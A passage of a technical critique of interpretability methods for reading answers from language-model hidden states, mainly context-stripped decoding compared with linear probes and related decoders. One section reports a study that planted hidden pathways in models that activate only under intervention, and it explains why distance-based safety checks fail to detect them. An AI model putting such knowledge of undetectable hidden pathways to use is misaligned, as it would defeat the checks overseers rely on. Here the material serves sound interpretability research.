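In the most direct test, Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people, which gave each person a country, a favourite food and other attributes. The decoder had not seen these biographies. The LatentQA decoder got the country right 72 percent of the time when the attributes fitted the names, 3 percent when the investigators shuffled the attributes among the people, and zero percent when the names and attributes were pure fantasy. On the shuffled set, the decoder's answers matched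 the original attributes more often than the ones the target model had learned, so it was evidently guessing from the names.

They then gave the fantasy facts to the decoder but not to the target model. Averaged over the six attributes, the LatentQA decoder was right 27 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent when both models had learned the facts. Patchscopes was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these correct answers are luck. But if the decoders had been reading the target model's knowledge, removing it should have lowered their accuracy.

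This objection applies less to CSD than to the methods that Li and colleagues tested. The target run contains no program from which the model could read the answer. The model can't know the answer from elsewhere either, because Chen and colleagues vary the programs' starting values and randomise their variable names, and no fact about the world determines the value of `result`. The decoder's own abilities are also less of a problem, because the decoder is the rest of the same model and CSD tests whether those particular layers can get from the state to the answer. A baseline that sees the full text wouldn't help, because the model could work out the answer from the program. CSD instead subtracts a baseline that has the question line but no copied state.

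Even with the program removed, the state itself could carry a copy of it. If the state at the quotation mark encoded the starting values and the number of passes, the remaining layers could try to run the loop. A single state holds less of a prompt than the states at all positions in a layer. In the reconstruction experiment, answers from the rebuilt text averaged 0.64 when the rebuilding model had the states at all positions, and 0.26 or 0.31 (depending on the rebuilding model) when it had one. But those prompts were ordinary sentences, and the essentials of a loop over two small numbers take up much less space.

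### Failed decodings

A decoder can also miss information that the hidden states contain. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) without saying it. They then trained activation oracles on the states of these copies. One would expect an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy to be especially good at finding "leaf".

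Oracles did worse when they were trained on a copy with the same secret word. On the copies trained most strongly to give helpful hints, these oracles named the word 35 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 94 percent for an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B. A likely explanation is that the word left a constant trace in all of the oracle's training inputs, and the oracle learned to ignore it because it never helped distinguish one training answer from another.

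Linear probes on the same copies' states identified the word with an average accuracy of 98.3 percent in one setting and more than 99 percent in all the others. These results don't quite prove that the states contained the word, because states from the same copy appeared in both the training and the test data. As Bersia and Gaintseva point out, a probe could have learned to recognise the copy. The first oracle's 94 percent is better evidence, because that oracle wasn't trained on any of the copies and still produced the word itself.

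The information also seems to have reached the oracles that failed to report it. A linear probe near the top of the "leaf" oracle could tell the five words apart 97 percent of the time. But when the "leaf" copy had been told to think of its word, the typical rank of "leaf" under a logit lens at the same layer was about 12,100, compared with 11 in the oracle trained on the original model. Undoing the "leaf" oracle's training only in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word, which means that much of the failure arises in the oracle's own processing.

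CSD trains no decoder, so it can't develop a blind spot this way. But the model's remaining layers may also fail to output information that a linear probe can read from the state. Such a failure tells us something about the model only if those layers could have done no better with the state in its original context, because transferring the state can itself cause the failure.

The methods compare as follows:

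| Method | What the decoder doesn't see | What does the decoding | Trained to decode? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSD | The program | The same model's remaining layers | No | The top digit is the correct result |
| Patchscopes, for attributes | The original sentence | The same model or another | No, except for a mapping between different models | The answer appears within 20 tokens |
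| Task vectors | The worked examples | The same model's remaining layers | No | Accuracy near that with the examples and above that without |
| SelfIE | The original prompt | The same model | No | A fitting description |
| Superscopes | The original prompt | The same model, from an amplified vector | No | A fitting description |
| LatentQA | The text of the original prompt | A fine-tuned copy of the model | Yes | A correct answer to a question about the states |
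| Activation oracles | The text of the original prompt | A fine-tuned copy of the model | Yes | A correct answer to a question about the states |
| Filler-token decoding | The prompt and the output, which only the judge lacks | The logit lens and a separate language model | No | The hidden values are among the top two guesses |

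## Errors introduced by the target prompt and the transfer

When CSD gives a wrong digit, the copied state may lack the answer, or the question line, the scoring or the transfer itself may have caused the error. The last three can also produce a correct digit from a state that doesn't support it.

### Correcting for the question line

The models favour the digit 1 when the question line has no program above it. In the median target run of Chen and colleagues, the most likely digit was about fifteen times as probable as the least likely one, a difference of $\ln 15 \approx 2.7$ in logits. If a state from an early layer contains only weak evidence for another digit, 1 could easily remain the most likely answer.

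Baseline subtraction is meant to remove this head start:

$$z_{\text{CSD}}^{\ell} = z_{\text{patch}}^{\ell} - z_{\text{base}}$$

Here $z_{\text{base}}$ holds the logits of the question line run on its own. Subtracting logits amounts to dividing probabilities, so for each token $i$

$$p_{\text{CSD}}(i) \propto \frac{p_{\text{patch}}(i)}{p_{\text{base}}(i)}.$$

CSD therefore ranks digits by how much likelier the copied state has made them, so its top-ranked digit may not be the most likely one. Suppose the question line alone gives the 1 a probability of 0.45 and the 5 a probability of 0.05, and the copied state changes these to 0.40 and 0.30. CSD returns 5 because its probability has risen sixfold while that of the 1 has fallen slightly, even though the 1 is still likelier.

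If a state contains no useful information, all these ratios are close to 1 and small fluctuations decide which digit ranks highest. Chen and colleagues therefore add an eleventh option, a residual class for all non-digit tokens, to match the eleven classes of the linear probe. If the residual class scores highest, CSD has found no digit.

Chen and colleagues write that the "no digit" class "aggregates" the corrected scores of the other tokens, but they don't give the formula, which determines how high a digit must score to beat the class. The Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. If the class sums the exponentiated scores and most of those scores are near zero, a digit needs a corrected score of about 12 to win. If the class averages them, a digit needs only a small lead. Under the preprint's original title, Chen and colleagues also describe a CSD distribution over just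 the ten digits, which excludes "no digit" as a result.

The subtraction would be exact if the question line added the same amount to each logit with and without the copied state. But the transfer overwrites the state at the quotation mark, including any preference for the 1 that the lower layers of the target run had already written there. The baseline still includes that preference, so CSD may subtract a preference that is no longer in the patched run, and more of it at higher layers. The copied state may offset this error, because it was also computed with the question line in context (at the end of the full prompt) and may carry a similar preference.

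To test how much the results depend on the subtraction, Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with $z_{\text{patch}}^{\ell}$ in place of $z_{\text{CSD}}^{\ell}$. In all sixteen models, the linear probe still succeeded before the probe and CSD succeeded together. This is limited support, because joint success can't come before the probe's own success and the subtraction doesn't affect the probe. The first jointly correct layers changed, as did the shares of programs in each of the preprint's four outcome categories, but Chen and colleagues don't report by how much. They conclude that the subtraction is needed for stable labels on individual programs. The changes also mean that some of those labels depend on the choice of scoring method.

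### The same problem with purple broccoli

Patchscopes has a similar weakness when a hidden state encodes something that conflicts with what a model usually associates with a word. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran models on sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli", copied the states at "broccoli", and inserted them at the "x" in "The color of x is green or purple?", but the models often answered "green".

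For each of 1,146 nouns, the researchers chose the two colours that most often occur with it in a large collection of text. They classed a noun as biased if a model given no context picked the more common colour regardless of which colour the question named first. They tested four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, always with the less common colour in the source prompt. On average, the models reported that colour 18.84 percent less often for biased nouns than for the others, with a range of 11.84 to 28.47 percent.

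Their remedy, BALOR (Bias Alignment through Logit Recalibration), compares the patched run with an unpatched one in which the noun itself stands in place of "x". It scores the answers by

$$(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{patch}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{contrast}},$$

where $z_{\text{contrast}}$ comes from "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Dividing by $1+\alpha$ doesn't change the ranking and makes the method easier to compare with CSD:

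$$z_{\text{patch}} - \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,z_{\text{contrast}}$$

Gong and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 4, so they subtracted between 29 and 80 percent of the contrast logits. CSD subtracts 100 percent of its baseline, which BALOR approaches only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. Gong and colleagues also prove that the log-odds between two answers change in proportion to $\alpha$. A large enough $\alpha$ therefore ranks one answer above another if its relative odds are even slightly higher in the patched run than in the contrast run. CSD applies this extreme form of the rule at every layer.

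On the colour questions, the more stable of BALOR's two modes raised the share of answers that matched the source prompt from 23.40 to 56.42 percent for Llama3-8b and from 48.20 to 73.45 percent for Qwen3-4b. Gong and colleagues describe the largest gain as 33 percent in relative terms, but their results show a gain of 33 percentage points, which more than doubles the original share. BALOR wasn't always the best method. When the prompt gave worked examples of gender questions, BALOR scored 37.74 percent with Llama2-7b, while telling the model to use only internal evidence scored 82.08 percent.

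These gains are hard to interpret because the right answer was always the one the model disfavoured. Penalising the favoured answer would therefore raise the score even if the copied state contained no information about the colour. A test with "Here is a green broccoli" would show whether the method overcorrects. A score of 50 percent is also poor, because Gong and colleagues average over both orders of the two options, so a model that always picks the first one would reach 50 percent.

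CSD has a corresponding risk for programs whose result really is 1. The subtraction penalises 1 whether the patched run favours it because of the question line or the program.

### What CSD should return at the last layer

The last layer offers a simple way to find out how much the scoring changes. No attention or MLPs remain above it, so the patched logits are those of the full run, $z_{\text{full}}$. Chen and colleagues don't draw the consequence for CSD, but it follows from their definitions:

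$$z_{\text{CSD}}^{L-1} = z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{base}}$$

Any disagreement between CSD and the model's own answer must then come from the subtraction or from the way the scoring groups the tokens. With invented logits for three of the digits, it could arise like this:

| | 1 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, and patched run at the last layer | 12.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Question line alone | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
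| After subtraction | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

The model answers 1, but CSD returns 5. Subtracting 40 percent of the baseline would tie the two digits at 8, so BALOR's formula would also reverse their order for any $\alpha$ above two thirds.

In general, subtraction puts digit $j$ ahead of the model's choice $k$ when the model's preference for $k$ over $j$ is weaker in the full run than after the question line alone:

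$$z_{\text{full},k} - z_{\text{full},j} < z_{\text{base},k} - z_{\text{base},j}$$

If the most likely digit in a target run is fifteen times as probable as the least likely one, subtraction can't overturn a choice between two digits that the model makes with odds of more than fifteen to one. If subtraction causes most of the disagreement, it should affect programs on which the model is only moderately confident, and it should overturn the answer 1 most often.

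The preprint's results suggest that CSD often disagrees with the model's own answer. For 1,460 programs, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B answered correctly but the probe and CSD never both succeeded at the same layer. Last-layer CSD was right for only 28.4 percent of these programs, so it got about 1,045 wrong.

The 28.4 percent overstates how often the probe and CSD disagree in general, because the group excludes every program on which both succeed at the last layer. The model answered about 11,300 of the 24,300 programs correctly, so the 1,045 programs make up about 9 percent of its correct answers. The share could be higher, because CSD may also have failed at the last layer on programs where it succeeded at a lower one.

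Last-layer CSD can also be right when the model is wrong, as it is if the program in the table returns 5. If the probe is right too, the program counts as one whose answer was ready and then lost in later layers, even if the probe and CSD first agreed at the last layer and there are no later layers.

An investigator can use stored results to check that the last layer's patched logits, before subtraction, match those of the full run up to rounding. A mismatch means the code has an error, such as normalising the state twice. If the logits match, any disagreement between the model and last-layer CSD on a program comes from the scoring alone. Another test, which works at every layer, is to copy the target run's own state back into that run. This should give a corrected logit of exactly zero for every token.

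### Two checks on the transfer

Below the last layer, the transfer also matters. Chen and colleagues ran two checks on it with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

In one test, the researchers left the full prompt in place and, without copying any hidden states, blocked attention from the question line to the program in all layers above a chosen cut. Repeating this for every cut layer gave a curve of accuracy by depth for each of the six program families. These curves had a mean correlation of 0.978 with the curves from context-stripped decoding (CSD). In the other test, they inserted the same copied states as in CSD into three alternative target prompts, and the resulting curves had a mean correlation of 0.971 with those for the original prompt.

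So the general shape of the curves doesn't depend on one particular wording or on moving the state to another prompt. But a correlation between curves doesn't measure whether their levels agree. If CSD's accuracy rose from 10 to 64 percent over the 28 layers and another method's accuracy was exactly half as high at every layer, the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation therefore can't rule out a transfer that ruins half of all sound states at every depth.

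The correlation also barely drops when one method lags another by a few layers. Suppose one method's accuracy is flat through layer 7, rises in a straight line until layer 21 and is flat again after that. If a second method follows the same curve three layers later, the correlation between the two is 0.97, about what Chen and colleagues found for the alternative prompts. Their result is therefore compatible with a three-layer difference in when answers become decodable.

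The curves also don't show whether the two methods succeed on the same programs. At a layer where each method is right on half the programs, they could be right on the same half or on opposite halves. The preprint assigns its labels to individual programs, so testing those labels would require comparing the methods program by program and reporting how often they agree and how far apart their first correct layers are.

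In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took each program's state from the first jointly correct layer, where CSD is right by definition, and inserted it into the line `# The value of x is "`. They applied no subtraction and allowed any token as the answer. The model produced the right digit in only 20 to 44 percent of cases, depending on the family. The experiment changed the variable name, the scoring and the set of possible answers at once, so the new prompt may not be the main cause of the failures. Using the first layer at which each program succeeded also favours lucky successes. Still, a state that counts as ready under one set of conditions often isn't decodable under another.

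### Why a sound state might fail to decode

The attention-blocking check has a useful property that allows one suspected cause of failure to be ruled out. Suppose an investigator copied the states of the entire question line into the target run and not just the last one. Above the cut, these positions would start from the same states as in the blocked run, could attend to the same positions, and would be the same distances apart. With rotary position embeddings, which depend only on distance, the two runs would then give the same result, apart from rounding. (This assumes that the target prompt has no special starting token, which some models add.)

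The move to an earlier position therefore makes no difference in itself. When blocking succeeds on a program and CSD fails under the same scoring, the difference must come from the other states in the question line, which CSD takes from a run without the program.

The hidden states in the stripped prompt may lack information that the words `result` and `is` had picked up in the full prompt. They may also differ from the states that the copied state was computed with. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, and give that token an unusual hidden state. If the model adds no starting token, the first token is part of the program in the full prompt but is the `#` of the question line in the stripped prompt. The `#` may therefore draw a lot of attention in the stripped prompt even though it was unremarkable in the full prompt,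 and its contribution to the quotation mark's hidden state will also be different.

The blocked run, by contrast, keeps the original states of the question line but prevents these positions from attending to the first token, so their attention shifts to other positions. Because CSD and blocking disturb the model in partly different ways, the similarity between their curves is more reassuring than it would be if they were two versions of the same procedure.

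Context-stripped decoding (CSD) removes the program from view, and a state copied from an earlier layer passes through more layers without it. In a 28-layer model, a state copied after layer 5 passes through 22 layers under these unusual conditions, while one copied after layer 25 passes through two. If each layer adds a little distortion, early states will fail more often than late ones even if they contain equally usable answers. The same pattern would appear if the model only gradually put the answer into usable form, so the test itself may cause part of the delay between the probe's success and CSD's.

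Chen and colleagues showed in the same model that the method of insertion can greatly affect the result. For programs that the model ended up getting wrong, they took the state from the first jointly correct layer and inserted it a few layers higher in the same run. Replacing the later state with the earlier one corrected 10.4 percent of the answers on average. Rescaling the earlier state to the length of the later one raised this to 31.5 percent, and mixing 30 percent of the earlier state with 70 percent of the later one raised it to 47.8 percent at the nearest layer tested. CSD avoids this mismatch between layers by keeping each state at its own layer, but the experiment shows that a failed insertion does not necessarily mean that the state lacks the answer.

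### States outside the model's normal range

Patching may put a model into conditions it never meets in ordinary use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three common kinds of intervention and found that each shifted the hidden states away from their normal distribution by more than normal states differ from one another.

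Their simplest proof shows that a patch can combine two normal states into an abnormal one. It represents the normal states as a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on the disc's edge. A patch that takes the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.

CSD copies a whole vector, so the inserted state is one the model produced. But the argument still applies if all the states at a layer are treated as one long vector, because CSD takes the end of that vector from the source run and the rest from the target run. This puts a state computed from a program next to states computed without one, a combination an ordinary run would almost never produce.

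Such a departure may be harmless. If $v$ is the difference from a normal state and $F$ stands for the remaining layers, it changes nothing when

$$F(h + v) = F(h).$$

Grant and colleagues contrast this with what they call pernicious cases, in which the unusual state activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. In CSD, such a pathway could even produce the correct digit from a state that the model could not have decoded normally.

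Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) tested whether such successes can be recognised. They planted hidden pathways in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the preprint's main model. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could respond when an intervention pushed the model outside its usual range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify exactly which successes depended on them. The models had to choose between singular and plural verbs or between "he" and "she", and the study covered about 1.4 million interventions.

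The distance from a patched state to the nearest normal state was a poor way to detect misleading successes, which used a planted pathway. The researchers measured how often a misleading success had a larger distance than a genuine one, where 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task the scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading successes tended to be closer to normal states than the genuine ones. The score did not exceed 0.62 on either task.

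This casts doubt on some practical safeguards. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, fits a normal distribution to the states from ordinary runs and flags a patched state if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, which accounts for how much the states usually vary in each direction, exceeds 2. A threshold of 2 makes sense for a single number, but the typical distance for a vector of $d$ normally distributed numbers is about $\sqrt{d}$, or 10 for a vector of only 100 numbers, so the rule would flag nearly every ordinary state as well. With CSD, a check at the point of insertion would also be likely to miss problems, because the copied state comes from an ordinary run and should look normal on its own, and anything unusual would appear only in the layers above.

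Liu and Chen therefore test those layers by rerunning the intervention while keeping each MLP unit within its range in ordinary runs that give the same answer. They then measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The test identified the misleading successes with scores of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range. On the three larger models, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

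The researchers also applied the test to models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one kind of intervention on the verb task. For that intervention, they excluded the hidden-state directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, then used training to select a direction from the rest for its effect on the answer.

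The 30 percent is a poor estimate for CSD, which has no such training step and so doesn't search for unusual pathways. The low figures for the other models don't carry over either, because the prompts in that study differed in only one word, so the patched state entered a nearly familiar context, whereas CSD removes an entire program. The same test could be applied to CSD by recording each MLP unit's range of values in ordinary runs that answer 5 with the program present, then holding the units to those ranges when a copied state leads to a 5. If the 5 then disappeared, the original success would have relied on activity outside those ranges. If the 5 remained, the model could still have reached it through an unusual combination of normal values.

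## Comparing the decoding with a linear probe

Chen and colleagues pair CSD with a linear probe. Both take the same hidden state and return one of eleven answers, a digit from 0 to 9 or "no digit". The answer is available at that layer if the probe gives the right digit, and the state is ready if CSD gives it too.

At many layers the probe is right and CSD is wrong. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model has the answer at those layers but can't yet use it. But the two readouts may also disagree because one is more sensitive than the other, or because of how the investigator picks the layers to compare.

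### How the linear probe is built

For each model, program family and layer, they fit a separate logistic regression. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with 28 layers and six families, needs 168 of them. Each regression chooses its weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2-\sum_n \log p_{W,b}\big(t^*_n \mid h_n^{\ell}\big),$$

where $t^*_n$ is the result that Python returns for training program $n$. The first term discourages large weights. The second rewards the probe for giving the correct result a high probability.

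The training programs resemble those in CUE-Bench but don't overlap with them. Chen and colleagues also keep all the layers of each program together when they split the data into training and test sets.

To teach the probe the "no digit" class, they lift the single-digit limit and generate programs that return, for example, 15. They include about as many of these programs as they have for an average digit. They add this class so that the probe doesn't have to pick a digit when the evidence for every digit is weak.

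The probe may not do this well, because it learns to recognise large results, which is different from recognising a lack of information. (A large result also differs from CSD's "no digit". If a program returns 15, a model that splits numbers into digits should output 1, so CSD's right answer would be 1.) When a state contains nothing about the result, a logistic regression falls back on the most common answer in its training data. If that answer is 4 for the loop programs used in training, the probe answers 4 for all such states. Every program that returns 4 would then count as having an available answer from the lowest layer.

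The probes are fairly accurate at their best layers. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, their accuracy there ranges from 72.2 percent for function calls to 95.7 percent for programs that only pass a value along. Even over the lowest 15 percent of layers, accuracy averages between 20 and 72 percent, depending on the model and the program family.

Chen and colleagues checked that the rise in accuracy with depth doesn't come from incomplete training. They trained equivalent classifiers on the arithmetic programs for 200 passes through the data. The classifiers for the deepest layers stabilised after about 25 passes, and those for the shallow layers remained less accurate throughout.

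### Landmarks and outcomes

Let $\hat t_P^{\ell}$ be the probe's answer at layer $\ell$, $\hat t_C^{\ell}$ the answer from CSD, and $t^*$ the correct result. The first probe-correct layer (FPCL) and the first jointly correct layer (FJC) are

$$\mathrm{FPCL}=\min\{\ell:\hat t_P^{\ell}=t^*\},\qquad \mathrm{FJC}=\min\{\ell:\hat t_P^{\ell}=t^*\text{ and }\hat t_C^{\ell}=t^*\}.$$

Chen and colleagues call the interval between them brewing:

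$$\Delta_{\text{brew}}=\mathrm{FJC}-\mathrm{FPCL}$$

On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the first probe-correct layer comes at 14 percent of the model's depth on average, and the first jointly correct layer at 50 percent. Brewing lasts 10.7 layers on average, or 38 percent of depth. This differs from the 36-point gap between the first two averages because each average covers only the programs for which the quantity exists. Across the sixteen models, the mean length of brewing ranges from 24 to 42 percent of depth.

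Each program then gets one of four labels. Two of them depend on how strongly CSD favours a single digit in roughly the last quarter of the layers, $\mathcal W=\{\ell\ge\lfloor 3L/4\rfloor\}$. In a 28-layer model these are layers 21 to 27. If $\Phi_C^{\ell}(t)$ is the probability that CSD gives digit $t$ at layer $\ell$, its late average is

$$\bar\Phi(t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal W|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal W}\Phi_C^{\ell}(t).$$

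| Outcome | Is there a jointly correct layer? | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Yes | The model outputs the right digit |
| Overprocessed | Yes | The model outputs anything else |
| Misresolved | No | Some digit has a late average of at least 0.5 |
| Unresolved | No | Every digit has a late average below 0.5 |

Suppose that, for the loop program that returns 5, the probe first gives 5 at layer 4, and the probe and CSD first both give 5 at layer 13. Brewing then lasts nine layers. The program is resolved if the model outputs 5 and overprocessed if it outputs 4. If the two readouts never give 5 at the same layer, the program is misresolved if CSD gives the digit 4 a late average of 0.6, and unresolved if the highest late average for any digit is 0.4.

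A fifth label, "no brewing", covers the programs for which the probe is never right. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this label applies to 650 of the 24,300 programs, which are excluded from the percentages for the other four outcomes.

The threshold of 0.5 only separates misresolved programs from unresolved ones. When Chen and colleagues varied it from 0.40 to 0.60, the share of each changed by up to 6.9 percentage points. Varying the start of the late window from 65 to 85 percent of depth changed the shares by up to 2.5 points. They point out that programs moved between the two classes gradually, without a jump near 0.5. But misresolved programs are only 8.5 percent of the total for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so a change of 6.9 points is large for that class. The distinction between settling on a wrong digit and settling on none therefore depends quite a lot on the threshold.

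### What guessing alone would produce

Joint success requires the probe to succeed, so the order of the two landmarks isn't evidence of anything. The size of the gap between them might be evidence, but some gap would appear even if neither readout could recover any information from the state.

Suppose that both readouts simply guess at each of 28 layers. Each guess is right 10 percent of the time, independently of the other readout and of all other layers. Then

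$$P(\text{the probe is right at least once})=1-0.9^{28}\approx 0.95,$$

$$P(\text{both are right at the same layer at least once})=1-0.99^{28}\approx 0.25.$$

Nearly every program would have an "available" answer, and a quarter of them would reach "readiness".

There would also be a brewing interval. If the first joint success comes at the $j$-th layer from the bottom, the two readouts were not both right at any earlier layer. At each of those layers, the probe was therefore right with probability $0.09/0.99=1/11$. This gives an expected gap of

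$$j-11\left(1-\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^{j}\right)$$

layers. Averaged over all possible values of $j$, the gap is 6.7 layers, or 24 percent of the model's depth. The smallest mean that Chen and colleagues report for any of their models is also 24 percent.

But real layers aren't independent. Each one adds to the state below it, so a readout that outputs 4 by chance at one layer will often output 4 at the next. In the extreme case, each readout would repeat a single random answer at every layer. The probe would then succeed on 10 percent of programs, both readouts would succeed together on 1 percent, and there would be no gap. The calculation shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

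Guessing also can't explain all the data. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, about 66 percent of all programs have a jointly correct layer, well above the 25 percent expected from independent guesses.

Still, a program counts as ready if any of the 28 layers is jointly correct, which raises the number that qualify. Of the arithmetic programs, 59 percent have such a layer, but Chen and colleagues report a maximum CSD accuracy of only 35 to 40 percent on these programs and the function calls. If that is the accuracy at the best single layer, CSD is wrong at that layer for about a third or more of the arithmetic programs that count as ready.

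To check for fleeting joint successes, they repeated the analysis and required two or three correct layers in a row. Of the joint landmarks, 83.9 percent met the two-layer requirement and 74.6 percent met the three-layer one. Only about 1 percent of the joint successes of two independent guessers would meet the two-layer requirement, so most of the observed ones aren't isolated lucky guesses. Some could still be guesses that persist from layer to layer. About a quarter of the joint landmarks fail the three-layer test, so those programs count as ready only under a more lenient definition.

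The narrow confidence intervals in the preprint don't resolve this problem. Chen and colleagues resampled the programs 10,000 times and found that the average landmarks barely changed. But resampling measures how much an average depends on which programs are in the sample. The guessers' gap of 6.7 layers would be just as stable.

A better comparison drops the joint criterion and looks at when each readout, taken alone, is first right. The linear probe was right no later than CSD in 74.2 percent of samples. The definitions don't guarantee this order, so it is stronger evidence than the order of the two landmarks.

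But 50 percent is the wrong benchmark for it. Suppose the probe guesses right with probability $p_P$ at each layer and CSD with probability $p_C$. With enough layers, the probe is first, or ties, with probability

$$\frac{p_P}{1-(1-p_P)(1-p_C)}.$$

If both are 10 percent, this is 53 percent, because ties count in the probe's favour. If the probe guesses right 22 percent of the time, it rises to 74 percent. A probe that has learned only which results are common could plausibly be right that often in the families with more uneven results. CSD hasn't learned which results are common, and baseline subtraction removes the question line's own bias toward particular digits.

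Chen and colleagues also averaged the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. This average starts near 0.1, about what an even guess would give, and rises through the layers around the average first probe-correct layer. It is the most convincing reply to the worry about lucky guesses because it doesn't select the layer at which the probe got lucky on each program. The rise is therefore good evidence that information about the result builds up in those layers. To establish the gap in the same way, one would compare this average with CSD's, layer by layer.

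### A trained readout against an untrained one

Even a gap free of selection effects might reflect only a difference in sensitivity. The probe is trained on thousands of correct answers to find the best way to weigh the numbers in the hidden state, while CSD uses only the model's existing weights.

Suppose the evidence for the right digit grows steadily from 0 at the bottom of the model to 1 at the top, and the probe can detect it from 0.14 upwards but CSD needs 0.5. The probe would then first succeed at 14 percent of depth and CSD at 50 percent, as they do on average in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. But this imaginary model does the same thing at every layer and never switches from computing the answer to converting it into a usable form. One gradual process, measured by two readouts with different thresholds, would therefore produce the same two depths as two separate stages of processing.

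A probe isn't always more sensitive than the decoding, even though it is trained. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared an untrained Patchscope with linear probes, the Patchscope did better on half of the attributes, and at least one probe failed completely because it had fewer than 15 examples. In CUE-Bench, though, a program generator can produce as many examples as an investigator wants, so the probe probably has the advantage.

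A trained probe can also use anything that correlates with the right answer. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, measured how much one such shortcut, prompt length, contributed. He trained probes to predict, from the state at the end of a prompt, whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would write code that passes its tests. On 444 programming tasks, the probe scored 0.881. (The score is the chance that a task the model passes ranks above one it fails, so 0.5 is guessing.) Prompt length alone scored 0.657, presumably because longer problems tend to be harder.

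He then estimated how each number in the hidden state varies with prompt length, subtracted that variation, and retrained the probe. It still scored 0.842, so length accounted for little of its success.

In CUE-Bench, the obvious shortcut for a probe is to use the digits in the program text. In a program that calls `process(7)`, attention in a low layer may carry weak information about every digit in the prompt to the quotation mark. If 7 is the only digit, a probe can predict 7 before the model has begun to follow the call.

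*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* found several cases in which probes recovered what the prompt stated instead of what the model had to compute. In a task about moving objects between boxes, probes recovered the initial contents with 54 to 87 percent accuracy but the current contents with only 0 to 29 percent. On a benchmark that asks for the output of short Python functions, probes at the answer position recovered the input at 12.7 to 16 times the chance rate but the output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times. On standard Python exercises, probes for a variable's final value did about as well as picking at random from the visible values.

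Di Cicco's correction could be adapted to test for this. An investigator would count how often each digit occurs in a program, subtract the part of the hidden state that varies with those counts, and retrain the probes. The test would suit loops whose result doesn't appear in the text. If a program only passes a value along, the result is one of the digits in the text, so the correction would also remove some of the genuine signal.

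Han and colleagues shuffle the training labels as a control, to measure how much a probe can fit when the labels are unrelated to its inputs. This control wouldn't expose the shortcut, because shuffling also destroys the link between the digits in the text and the answer.

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its hidden states, even when that information is real. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true statement. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many separate features, to compare the features the probe uses with those that affect the model's output. The two sets overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing features in both sets changed the output in up to 27 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for features that only the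 probe used and 1 percent for random features.

So if a probe is correct at layer 4 and CSD is correct at layer 14, the model may have computed the answer separately in the later layers rather than converted the information the probe found.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* instead trains a linear probe to predict whether copying a state into another run will produce the right answer. For CSD, a similar probe would compare states that decode correctly with states that don't, and might show what the latter lack. The investigator would have to make sure that the probe didn't just detect which layer a state comes from or how easy its program is. The paper's probes avoid the first problem because each covers a single layer. No question appears in both their training and test data.

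### Correct outputs without readiness

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B correctly answered 1,460 of the 8,255 programs that had no jointly correct layer. That is 17.7 percent, compared with the 10 percent that Chen and colleagues take as the guessing rate. If readiness were necessary for a correct answer, the model should have done no better than chance on these programs. The excess comes entirely from programs on which the probe succeeded at some layer. Of the 650 programs on which the probe never succeeded, the model answered 65 correctly, or exactly 10 percent.

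These successes come mostly from the easy programs. Among programs without readiness, the model answered 32 percent correctly when there was a single function call and only 4 percent when there were three nested calls. For programs that only pass a value along, the correct digit appeared in the text in 91.5 percent of the correct cases and 64.2 percent of the wrong ones. For loops, the two rates were similar.

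Chen and colleagues attribute these cases to information that the model takes from the original context, which CSD removes. The pattern fits this explanation, since a model could copy a visible digit from the program in one of its upper layers without ever having a hidden state from which it could produce that digit without the context.

But the last-layer check showed that the lost context can explain CSD's failures only at lower layers. At the last layer, CSD was right on only 28.4 percent of these programs, and its errors there can only come from the scoring.

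On the roughly 415 programs that CSD got right at the last layer, the linear probe must have been wrong, because otherwise those programs would have had a jointly correct layer. The model's own unembedding gave the right digit from the last state in all 1,460 cases. For these programs, the lack of readiness at the last layer is therefore due to the two readouts, not the state.

### Doubts about the overprocessed class

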